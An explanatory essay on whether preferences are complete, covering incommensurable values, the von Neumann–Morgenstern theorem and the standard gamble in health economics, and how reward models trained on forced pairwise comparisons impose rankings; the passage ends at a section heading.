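# Completeness in preference elicitation: incommensurable values, utility from lotteries, and reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

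## What it means for preferences to be complete and for values to be incommensurable

Preference elicitation means finding out what people prefer by asking them, watching what they choose or offering them bets. Economists use it to value things that have no market price, and AI developers use it to train language models to give answers that people like. Most of its methods depend on an assumption that decision theorists call completeness, which is that for any two options, a person either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.

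Consider a student with one offer to study law and another to study philosophy. She might prefer law, prefer philosophy, or consider the two exactly equal, in which case the smallest extra advantage on either side would settle the matter. Or she might accept none of these answers, because each option is good in ways the other is not and she has no way of weighing them against each other. Completeness rules out this fourth answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows a human judge to give any of the four answers when comparing two options.

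### Preferences and orders

A preference is a person's comparison of two options, and a preference relation is the list of all such comparisons over a set of options, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and tea over cocoa. Theorists usually define the list using one basic relation, "at least as good as", which they call weak preference. Two yes-or-no questions then describe the preference between any options A and B: is A at least as good as B, and is B at least as good as A?

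| Does she rate law at least as good as philosophy? | Does she rate philosophy at least as good as law? | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Law |
| No | Yes | Philosophy |
| Yes | Yes | Equal (indifference) |
| No | No | None of these |

Someone has complete preferences when, for every pair of options, they either prefer one to the other or are indifferent between them. For example, a diner who can rank every dish on a menu, allowing ties, has complete preferences over that menu.

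The last two rows are easy to confuse, since in both of them the student has no favourite. But indifference is a judgement in its own right, made up of two yeses, while the bottom row holds two noes. (Philosophers separate the two with the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better and asks whether it now wins.)

Transitivity, a separate condition from completeness, requires that someone who finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as cocoa, also finds tea at least as good as cocoa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates an objection to transitivity with a thousand cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain rates every neighbouring pair as equal but still much prefers the first cup to the thousandth. Preferences can be transitive without being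 complete, and most theories of incomplete preference keep transitivity.

Preferences that are both transitive and complete form a total order, a single ranking of all options, possibly with ties. Preferences that are only transitive form a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked. (Mathematicians say "preorder" where ties are possible.) *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a gardener who scores vegetables on taste, number of meals and price. Suppose, with invented figures, that tomatoes taste best, give 20 meals and cost €15. Potatoes are plainer, give 60 meals and cost €10. Radishes taste no better than potatoes, give 10 meals and cost €18. If the gardener cares only about price, she has a total order: potatoes, tomatoes, radishes. If she prefers one vegetable to another only when it is at least as good on every criterion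 and better on one, she has a partial order. She prefers both tomatoes and potatoes to radishes but has no ranking between tomatoes and potatoes.

### From orders to numbers

A utility function gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers the first. For the gardener who looks only at price, potatoes could get 3, tomatoes 2 and radishes 1. On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers matters, so 300, 7 and 1 would work just as well.

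An interval scale contains more information than a ranking because the differences between its numbers are also meaningful. Temperature is the standard example, since the difference between 41°C and 43°C is the same as the difference between 27°C and 29°C. An interval scale of utility could show that moving from radishes to tomatoes matters twice as much to the gardener as moving from tomatoes to potatoes. A ranking can't show this, so finding it out requires further evidence, usually the person's preferences over gambles.

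Real numbers are completely ordered, meaning that for any two, either one is larger or they are equal. A single utility function can therefore represent a preference for law, a preference for philosophy, or the two being equal, but not a case where none of these holds. A weaker requirement is that the preferred option must get the higher number, but a higher number need not mean that an option is preferred. The gardener with the partial order could then assign 3 to tomatoes, 2 to potatoes and 1 to radishes, or 2 to tomatoes, 3 to potatoes and 1 to radishes. Both lists respect all her preferences, but anyone who sees only one of them will naturally infer a preference between tomatoes and potatoes that she doesn't have.

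### Two senses of "incommensurable"

Philosophers often explain the absence of a ranking by saying that the values involved are incommensurable. The word has two relevant meanings, and many arguments have gone wrong by switching between them.

Two values are incommensurable when they cannot be measured in a common unit. The idea comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans concluded that the side of a square and its diagonal have no common measure, because no length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The philosopher Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* applies the idea to values such as pleasure and scientific achievement, which cannot both be measured in dollars or any other unit.

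Two options, such as the student's two courses, are incommensurate when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" in roughly this sense, while acknowledging that other writers use it differently. Some, including the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, treat "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Chang reserves "incomparable" for pairs between which no positive relation of value holds. She allows that when neither option is better and they are not equal, they might still be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity.

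Two options can be ranked even if no common unit measures them. The square is an example, since its diagonal is longer than its side. Chang gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend a bonus on a new car or give it to Oxfam. Perhaps no unit measures both the usefulness of the car and the moral worth of the gift, but the gift may still be morally better. Chang writes in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject that one alternative can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units". But if two options can't be ranked, no unit can measure everything that matters about them, because the totals in that unit would rank them.

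In the later essay, Chang holds that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis, because both presuppose measurement in units. In the 1997 essay, however, Chang suggests that these theories need comparability but can probably manage without a common unit. The 1997 position looks stronger for utility in the modern sense, because its numbers are constructed from a person's preferences and do not measure a quantity that the options contain. The lack of a common unit therefore poses no special difficulty if a person can rank the car and the gift, but an inability to rank them does.

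Both senses need qualifying, because every comparison is made in some respect. In another of Chang's examples, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present. Two careers may have no ranking by the sense of purpose they would give but a clear ranking by financial security. So if someone answering a questionnaire says they cannot compare A and B, the reason may be that the question did not specify in what respect to compare them.

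A person's preferences can have gaps for several reasons, and not all of them involve incommensurable values. If she says only that she cannot compare two options, any of these reasons could apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who must pick one of five objects, and knows which one she likes best, has no need to rank the other four. Some gaps would be filled in one particular way if the person had more information or thought harder. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Some may never be filled, because the person cannot weigh the options' advantages on a common scale. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

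### Three questions that are often run together

Whether rationality requires complete preferences is a question about norms, and neither surveys of what people prefer nor mathematics alone could answer it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to the standard one for people who cannot compare every pair of options. This removes one reason for insisting on completeness, that utility theory would be impossible without it, but does not settle whether a person with gaps in her preferences is making a mistake.

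Whether people's preferences are complete is a question for psychology. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory, asked readers to accept only "for the moment" that an individual has a clear preference between any two things. Cailloux and Destercke think that experiments have since refuted this assumption. They cite a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between the two, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing figure with the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Comparing that value with the true figure shows which programme each person ought to prefer, and it was the complete clean-up for only 12%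 of them.

Random slips could not easily produce a gap of that size. Cailloux and Destercke infer that many people had no settled preference. Their inference depends on their definition, which requires a preference to survive irrelevant changes in how someone asks about it. A defender of completeness could reply that people did have a settled preference and that one of the two procedures measured it badly. The beach study alone does not show which interpretation is right.

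The remaining question is whether a given method records preferences as complete when they are not. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains why this problem is easy to miss. If an economist assumes that preferences are complete, then choices reveal them almost directly, since someone who chooses law over philosophy must like law at least as much. Without that assumption, the same choice might come from someone who had no preference but had to choose something. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) extends this objection to AI systems that learn values from behaviour, arguing that where a person has no preference, their choices cannot reveal their values. However, Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness using a person's choices, given a weaker standard of consistency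 than economists usually impose. This requires a pattern of choices, not just one choice from a single pair.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. *Choices without preferences* (2025) rejects completeness both as a norm and as a description of people's psychology, but each claim needs its own support. Someone who believes that rational people have complete preferences still has reason to want a method that shows where real people's preferences are incomplete. A model that ignores incompleteness may be good enough for someone who sees nothing irrational in it, if they only need a rough forecast of what people will buy.

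### Where a method can impose completeness

A method can impose completeness through the answers it accepts. A forced choice accepts only "A" or "B". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the usual way of collecting comparisons for language models, in which an annotator sees two answers and must pick one, with no way to say that she cannot choose. If she sees the same pair again, she may well pick the other answer, and a system that assumes complete preferences will then attribute the change to faulty reasoning when she only lacked a preference. The matching task has a similar but less obvious limit. It accepts any figure, but only a figure, so it assumes that some figure would make the two options exactly equal.

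The analyst can also impose completeness after collecting the answers, even if the form includes a box for "cannot compare". Drago and colleagues report that machine learning practitioners commonly discard such comparisons and blame them on the judge's irrationality. Another shortcut is to count them as ties. Discarding a comparison loses the judge's answer, while counting it as a tie treats her as having said that the options are exactly equal and that any small improvement would decide the matter, which she did not say.

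A method can accept and keep every answer and still impose completeness through the model it fits. A reward model, which AI developers use in training language models, gives each output a single score. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so scoring every option ranks every pair, including pairs that nobody ranked. Suppose that people choose law over medicine in nine answers out of ten and philosophy over medicine in six out of ten, and that everyone asked to compare law with philosophy ticks "cannot compare". Scores fitted to the other answers still put law above philosophy.

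## Measuring utility with lotteries: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured how much more a person likes one option than another by the risks she would take to get the better one. They considered her preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as an operation with a 90% chance of success. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) sets out conditions on these preferences, and its second edition proves that anyone who meets them has a utility for every outcome on an interval scale.

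Health economists later turned the proof into an interview question called the standard gamble, which they use to measure how bad an illness is. The theorem explicitly assumes completeness, and the standard gamble relies on the same assumption, though interviewers rarely mention it.

### The four axioms

The conditions, or axioms, apply to a person's preferences between any lotteries L, M and N:

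- Completeness: she finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L, or both.
- Transitivity: if she finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, she finds L at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then she prefers a gamble between L and N to M when the chance of L is high enough, though still short of certainty. When the chance of L is low enough, though still above zero, she prefers M.
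- Independence: she finds L at least as good as M exactly when she finds a gamble between L and N at least as good as a gamble between M and N with the same probabilities. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks lotteries as she does. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

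EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

She finds L at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) is at least as large as EU(M). Her preferences determine the utility function except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Completeness is a stronger assumption here than it was for the diner with a menu. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states explicitly that the ranking has to cover all lotteries over the outcomes, not just the outcomes themselves, and even three outcomes produce infinitely many lotteries. Someone might easily rank full health above back pain and back pain above death, and still have no idea how back pain compares with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death.

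Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about this axiom. In a passage from their 1944 book, quoted by Karni and Vierø, they concede that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for someone who can neither state a preference between two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. They replied that indifference curves, which economists already used, need the same assumption because they connect bundles of goods that a consumer finds equally good. This is a fair answer to economists who accepted indifference curves and rejected numerical utility, but it gives no reason to think that anyone's preferences are complete. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also said that a theory without the axiom was possible and would make utility many-dimensional. They did not develop such a theory, but Aumann later did.

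### The construction, and where it uses completeness

The proof shows how to build the utility function. For example, a patient with chronic back pain might face three outcomes: full health, her present pain and death.

The construction starts by finding a best and a worst outcome. In *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, Peterson derives these from completeness, since a full ranking of finitely many outcomes must have a top and a bottom. A partial order need not have either. The gardener who could not rank tomatoes against potatoes preferred no other vegetable to either one, but she had no best vegetable. For the patient, the best outcome is full health, which gets utility 1, and the worst is death, which gets utility 0.

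The standard gamble assigns a utility to living with back pain by having a patient compare it with gambles that give full health with probability p and death otherwise. By continuity, she prefers to keep the pain when p is close to 0 and prefers the gamble when p is close to 1. Continuity also implies that a small enough change in p doesn't remove either preference. If she prefers the gamble at 90%, she must still prefer it at some probability slightly below 90%, and if she prefers the pain at 60%, she must still prefer it at some probability slightly above 60%. So there is no lowest probability at which she prefers the gamble and no highest probability at which she prefers the pain. Two such ranges can't cover every probability from 0 to 1, so she prefers neither option for at least one value of p.

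If she prefers neither option at this leftover value of p, completeness implies that she is indifferent between them. She can be indifferent at only one value, because raising the chance of full health always improves the gamble. If the gamble is exactly as good as the pain, any improvement makes it better than the pain. The value of p at which she is indifferent is the utility of back pain.

Without completeness, there may be a range of probabilities, such as 70% to 95%, at which she prefers neither the gamble nor the certain outcome. She is not indifferent anywhere in that range. If she were indifferent at 80%, she would prefer the gamble at 81%, by the small-improvement test, but she has no preference at 81% either.

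The rest of the proof extends the numbers to all lotteries. Suppose back pain has a utility of 0.85. By independence, she can replace it in any lottery with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death. A coin toss between back pain and death then becomes a 42.5% chance of full health, and its expected utility is 0.425. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and she always prefers a higher chance.

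### The standard gamble with one indifference point

*Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes the usual standard gamble as a choice between living with a given state of health for certain and taking a risky treatment that brings either full health or instant painless death. The interviewer looks for p by varying the treatment's chance of success until the person is indifferent. Because the method follows the theorem closely, *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of cancer patients' preferences, describes it as the gold standard for eliciting individual utilities.

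Joan, an invented patient, has chronic back pain. The interviewer first offers her a treatment that is certain to work, and she accepts. She also accepts when the chance of success is 95% and 90%. At 85% she is indifferent between the treatment and living with the pain, and at 80% she refuses. The interviewer then checks 86%, which she accepts, and 84%, which she refuses, so her utility for back pain is 0.85.

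Health economists multiply these numbers by years lived to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which many health services use to compare treatments. Ten years with Joan's back pain equal 8.5 QALYs and ten years in full health equal 10, so curing her for ten years gains her 1.5 QALYs.

### The standard gamble with a range

Another invented patient, Martha, has the same condition. She would accept the treatment at any chance of success above 95% and refuse it at any chance below 70%. From 70% to 95% she has no preference, but she is not indifferent. If she were indifferent at 80%, she would want the treatment at 85%, and she doesn't.

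Martha has no indifference point, but she would probably still give an answer if an interviewer asked for one, because researchers often define the point in a way that fits her hesitation. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes it as the point at which the respondent "cannot unequivocally decide". *Population preference values for health states*, a British leukaemia study, used a related method called the time trade-off, in which people choose between ten years of illness and a shorter life in full health. The study counted the point at which a participant "could not choose" as indifference. Both descriptions fit Joan at 85%, but they also fit Martha at every chance from 70% to 95%.

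Suppose the interviewer stops as soon as Martha cannot choose. Her utility then depends on the order of the questions.

| Search procedure | Chances of success offered, in order | Utility recorded for Martha |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down titration | 100%, 95% | 0.95 |
| Ping-pong | 100%, 10%, 90% | 0.90 |
| Bisection | 50%, 75% | 0.75 |
| Bottom-up titration | 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 70% | 0.70 |

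Joan would get 0.85 from every one of these searches if the interviewer used small enough steps. For Martha, a ten-year cure would be worth 0.5 quality-adjusted life years at one end of the table and 3 at the other. A health service that paid a fixed sum per quality-adjusted life year would pay six times as much for her treatment at the higher value as at the lower.

All these orders have been used or proposed. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* started with certain success and lowered its probability, while the oesophageal cancer study used ping-pong. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* worked upwards because earlier participants had found ping-pong hard to complete. *Time trade-off*, a review of that method, includes bisection, which halves the remaining interval at each step.

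Forcing Martha to choose would hide her hesitation without resolving it. If she kept her present health whenever she was unsure, every search would end near 0.95, and the number would look reliable because she had applied the same rule each time she was in doubt. If she instead repeated her previous answer until she had a reason to change it, working downwards would give about 0.70 and working upwards about 0.95, the reverse of the results in the table.

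She might also choose at random, and so could accept the treatment at 80% but refuse it at 85%. That would be a useful sign that something was wrong, but the internet panel's software prevented people from entering such answers, which its designers considered "fundamentally illogical". They would be illogical if both expressed preferences, but Martha would be choosing at random.

Asking the same question many times can show a range over which a person's answers vary, though an analyst may still reduce it to a single number. Butler et al. describe an early experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who offered a participant a bet with prizes between 7 and 16 cents, presenting each amount 14 times. He never took the bet at 7 cents and always took it at 16, but his answers varied between 9 and 12 cents. Mosteller and Nogee estimated that he would accept half the time at 10.6 cents, and used that figure.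 It is compatible with his having an exact threshold and making random errors around it, but also with his having no preference for part of the range.

### How much the search order matters in practice

*The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations* (Lenert, Cher and colleagues, 1998) reports a randomised trial of the effect of question order. Healthy paid volunteers read descriptions of life with Gaucher's disease, an inherited illness, including one state with severe anaemia and another with chronic bone pain. They then valued these states using one of two computer programs, which differed only in whether they searched by titration or ping-pong. Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration. When the researchers also varied the type of question, using the time trade-off as well as the standard gamble, average values for the same state differed by up to 0.28.

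The gap between the two search procedures persisted when the volunteers repeated the task two and three weeks later. This counts against the explanation that people have exact utilities and need some practice to report them. It also means that a larger sample would not help, because averaging cancels only random errors, and the search procedure pushes everyone's answer in the same direction. Lenert and colleagues suggest that elicitation may partly create the values it is supposed to measure.

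Their result fits Martha's case well, but it doesn't prove that the volunteers had incomplete preferences. The time trade-off review reports that the numbers in the opening questions pull later answers towards them, which could happen to someone with a definite preference. It also notes that people may work out that certain answers end a titration sooner. Some may misunderstand the task. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, 65% of 302 participants reported fully understanding it, and 56% found it difficult or a little difficult.

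The endowment effect, people's tendency to value what they already have more than the same thing when they don't have it, is similarly ambiguous. Morrison (2000), in *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, found it in standard gambles as well. Martha would show the effect if she kept whatever she had when in doubt. With back pain, she would refuse to exchange it for the 80% treatment, and if she already had a place on the treatment programme, she might refuse to give that up for a life with back pain. But someone with complete preferences who particularly dislikes losses could behave the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people whether they have a preference at all, which a search for one number doesn't do.

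### One scale for many values

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on how people misread the theorem, calls it "decision utility", a number that characterises a person's choices. Joan's 0.85 means that she would exchange her condition for an 85% chance of full health, not that her life contains 85% of the value of a healthy one. Critics of utility sometimes object that no single number could capture the value of health, which matters for work, friendship, freedom from pain and much else. Joan's utility doesn't depend on such a number. She might have a dozen different reasons for setting her threshold at 85%, with no common unit among them. Martha has no such threshold, so this reasoning doesn't justify giving her a utility.

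Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa showed in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) how to combine several values into a single scale without assuming a common unit. Suppose a state of health has two attributes, pain and mobility. The analyst first gives each attribute its own scale, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and uses standard gambles to place the levels in between. To value moderate pain, the analyst holds mobility constant and asks what chance of no pain, with the worst pain otherwise, would be as good as moderate pain for certain. The method requires the answer to be the same at every level of mobility, a condition called utility independence.

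The two scales still need weights. The analyst asks about "corner states", in which one attribute is at its best and the other at its worst. If a person is indifferent between a life with no pain but the worst mobility and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best level of both (and otherwise the worst of both), the weight on pain is 0.6. A matching question gives the weight on mobility. With weights k₁ and k₂, overall utility is:

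U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

If the weights add up to 1, the last term disappears and utility is a weighted average. With weights of 0.6 for pain and 0.4 for mobility, a state that scores 0.5 for pain and 0.8 for mobility has a utility of 0.62. The weights come entirely from the exchanges a person would accept, without anyone measuring pain in units of mobility.

But each of those exchanges needs an exact indifference point. *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* applied the method by asking patients to value single-attribute and corner states. Patients chose the highest risk of failure they would accept from a menu with steps of five percentage points. They could select only one risk, so a patient whose indifference point was a range would have had to pick a single value within it.

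The choice of a single weight can decide which of two conditions is worse. Suppose a patient's answers leave the weight on pain anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, with mobility getting the remainder. One condition scores 0.9 for pain and 0.3 for mobility, and another scores 0.4 for pain and 0.9 for mobility. With a weight of 0.5 on pain, their utilities are 0.60 and 0.65, so the first condition is worse. With a weight of 0.7, they are 0.72 and 0.55, so the second is worse. *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation* (2017) offers a way to keep such weights imprecise, so building a scale from trade-offs does not in itself require a single weight for each attribute.

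### Refusals to trade and absolute priority

Some people refuse every exchange the interviewer offers. Frank, a third invented patient, also has back pain and would take a cure that was certain to work. But he will not accept any additional risk of death, however small, to get rid of the pain.

| Chance of full health (otherwise death) | Joan | Martha | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
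| 80% | Refuses | No preference | Refuses |
| 90% | Accepts | No preference | Refuses |
| 99% | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| 100% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Frank gives survival absolute priority, which philosophers also call lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order. He compares any two lotteries by their chance of survival and considers pain only if those chances are equal. He can compare every pair this way, so his preferences are complete. But they violate continuity, because no chance of full health short of certainty is high enough for him to risk death.

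No single utility function fits Frank. If back pain had a utility of 0.999, he would accept a treatment with a 99.95% chance of success. If it had a utility of 1, he would be indifferent between back pain and full health, but he prefers full health. *Math appendix for* "Why you must maximize expected utility" shows that if the theorem's continuity axiom is dropped but completeness is kept, preferences can still be represented by a list of utilities in a fixed order of priority, an approach that goes back to the mathematician Melvin Hausner. Frank's list has two utilities, one for survival and one for health, and the health utility only breaks ties.

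Many textbooks state continuity in a stronger form, which is partly why Frank's case is easy to confuse with Martha's. In their version, whenever a person prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M. Martha violates this version too, since no gamble is exactly as good as her back pain. But she satisfies the weaker version given earlier. Her problem is that, unlike Frank, she has no preference over part of the range.

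Refusals to trade are common in real surveys. *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities* used the time trade-off with 200 people. 87% would give up some life to avoid the lasting effects of a stroke, but only 51% would to avoid those of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members*, a survey that included the general public, 12% of time trade-off responses gave up no time and another 26% gave up the maximum of ten years. More than a third of the answers were therefore at an end of the scale, and the procedure can't locate an indifference point that lies beyond it.

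Researchers usually score a refusal to trade time or gamble as a high utility. *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble* gave every such refusal the ceiling value of 0.95. For one condition, 23.3% of caregivers were willing to trade time, compared with 46.0% of other people, although the difference between the groups was statistically significant for only some of the conditions studied. A parent may think the illness is quite bad but refuse because she feels she must stay alive for her children. Scoring her refusal as 0.95 would then misrepresent her sense of duty as a judgement that the illness is mild.

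Few of these refusals are clear cases of absolute priority. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reports that people who want to stay alive "at all costs" are reluctant to give up any years, which sounds like Frank. In *Patient preferences for whole-body MRI or conventional staging pathways*, 37% of 138 patients let a single attribute, such as the accuracy of a scan, decide all their choices. But these patients may have been willing to trade that attribute for a larger benefit than any on offer, or may have focused on it to simplify a tiring task. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* adds that a refusal may be a protest against the exercise. People who gave survival absolute priority would not drive to a restaurant for a better dinner, since the journey slightly raises their chance of dying.

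A refusal could also come from someone like Martha, who keeps what she has when in doubt. An interviewer could check by offering much better odds and asking whether each refusal is a preference. Frank would still refuse at 99.99% and would call it a preference. Martha would accept at 99.99%, and would say that she had no preference when she refused at 80%.

Some answers do not fit the scale. In *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, participants thought aloud while they valued states of mental well-being. One would not live in the worst state however many good years came before it, which implied a utility of minus infinity. Another disliked the idea of the state that the researchers had set as the best, which implied that some other states had utilities above 1. This participant had a ranking, but with a different state at the top. Neither answer suggests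 that the participant was unable to compare the states.

### What the theorem requires and what the interview adds

The theorem assumes that a person's preferences meet all four axioms, including completeness, and, rightly or wrongly, Martha's do not. But Peterson also proves the converse, that anyone whose preferences a single utility function represents must satisfy the axioms. An economist who gives Martha a utility of 0.85 and treats its expected value as a guide to all her preferences is therefore committed to saying that she has a preference at every chance of success except 85%.

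The standard gamble interview produces a utility whether or not the respondent meets the axioms, while the theorem guarantees one only if she does. Leaving out the question about indifference does not by itself solve this. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* infers utilities from people's choices between fixed outcomes and gambles, without asking them for an indifference point. The equation that connects those choices to utilities still assumes that a person is indifferent at some exact probability.

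Lotteries can also measure a range if the interviewer allows for one. Some questionnaires ask people to tick the chances of success at which they are confident they would take the treatment and cross those at which they are confident they would refuse it. Martha could tick everything above 95%, cross everything below 70% and leave the rest blank. Her standard gamble would then give two numbers, 0.70 and 0.95, and a health service would have to decide openly what to do about the difference. Karni and Vierø have designed schemes that measure how incomplete a person's preferences are while giving her an incentive to answer honestly.

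## Choosing between two careers: the philosophical accounts of incommensurability

Martha had no preference between her back pain and an 80% chance of a cure. Philosophers have mostly studied missing preferences like hers in choices without lotteries, between two good things of different kinds. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal.

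Suppose that Nora, a graduate, has one offer from a law firm and another from an orchestra that pays $60,000 a year. If the orchestra paid only $30,000, law would clearly be the better career for her, and if it paid $150,000, music would be. Over a wide range between those salaries, she cannot say which is better. Philosophers disagree about why, and therefore about what her answer would mean if someone made her give one.

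### The small-improvement argument

Raz proposed a test for such cases, which Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), treat as the origin of the current debate. Two options are incommensurate if neither is better and some third option could be better than one of them without being better than the other. Chang later turned the test into an argument about a pay rise of ten dollars. For Nora, it has three premises:

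1. Music at $60,000 is not better than law, and law is not better than music at $60,000.
2. Music at $60,010 is better than music at $60,000.
3. Music at $60,010 is not better than law.

Law and music at $60,000 are therefore not equally good. If they were, the extra ten dollars would make music better than law, which would contradict premise 3. Neither is better than the other, by premise 1, so none of the three standard relations holds between them.

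The reasoning relies on the transitivity of "at least as good as", which most people on both sides accept, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Premise 2 is hard to doubt because the two music careers differ only in pay. Premises 1 and 3 compare careers of different kinds, and people accept them mainly because they are unwilling to call either career better. Much of the debate is about whether that unwillingness is good evidence that neither is better.

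An older version of the argument concerns preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published such an argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In this version, Nora prefers neither career, prefers more pay to less, and still does not prefer the better-paid music career to law. The two versions can lead to different conclusions, since one career might be better for Nora even if she prefers neither. Questionnaires are usually about preferences, but most explanations of the argument about value have a counterpart for preferences.

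### Accounts that accept the argument

Raz accepts all three premises and concludes that the careers are incomparable. Each has its own merits, and there is no further truth about how they compare overall. He thinks Nora still acts reasonably whichever she picks, because she has good reasons for each career and neither is worse than the other.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, also accepts the premises but denies that the careers are incomparable. Chang argues for parity, the fourth relation, with a chain of small steps. The chain starts with music at $30,000, which is clearly worse than law and therefore comparable with it. Each step adds $10 to the music salary. Chang holds that when two things are very different, such a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Music at $30,010 is therefore comparable with law, and after 3,000 steps, music at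 $60,000 is too. None of the three standard relations holds at that salary, so the careers must be on a par. Chang describes the difference between them as having a size but favouring neither career.

Arguments with this structure have often led to false conclusions. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson argues that "comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap", and that Chang's defence against this objection fails. Henrik Andersson questions the same part of the argument in *Parity and Comparability* (2016). Anyone who believes in incomparability already thinks that it begins somewhere along the chain, and so has little reason to accept Chang's assumption about small steps.

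The difference between Raz and Chang matters for choice. Chang holds that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, so Nora could justify choosing between careers that are on a par but not between incomparable ones. If the careers are on a par, she can give herself a reason to stay with law by committing herself to it. Parity would also be hard to express in numbers. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option a range of values cannot represent it. If so, a pair of figures like Martha's 0.70 and 0.95 would not fully describe how two options on a par compare.

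James Griffin and Derek Parfit proposed that the careers might be roughly equal. In Parfit's example, a novelist and two poets compete for a literary prize. Neither the Novelist nor the First Poet is worse than the other, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First but need not be better than the Novelist. On this account, the premises about Nora are true because they rule out only exact equality. "Roughly equal" does not mean that the difference is small or that the choice is unimportant. Parfit later called the relation imprecise equality and insisted that the imprecision does not come from vague words or missing knowledge, since someone who knew all the facts would still find it. It is less clear how this relation differs from parity. Chang interprets rough equality as one option being better by no definite amount, but according to the encyclopedia, Parfit's remarks are too elusive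 to settle the matter. The encyclopedia also lists Griffin among those who explain such cases by indeterminacy.

Wlodek Rabinowicz starts instead from which preferences are reasonable. Law is better than music if it would be unreasonable for Nora not to prefer it. The two are on a par if she could reasonably prefer either one, so two equally sensible graduates with the same offers could rank them in opposite ways. Economists can represent these permissible rankings with a set of utility functions, one for each ranking. Rabinowicz also allows for someone who has no preference, and counts 15 logically possible relations between two options, although some may never occur.

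Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, object that this analysis, which Rabinowicz has also defended with Alan Hájek, breaks an ordinary rule about "better". Suppose that reason permits Nora only to prefer law or to be indifferent. On Rabinowicz's definition, law is then at least as good as music, but music is not at least as good as law. Ordinarily it would follow that law is better, but Rabinowicz cannot say so, because reason does not require her to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result, but Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl take it as a reason to reject the analysis.

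### Refusing to put a price on something

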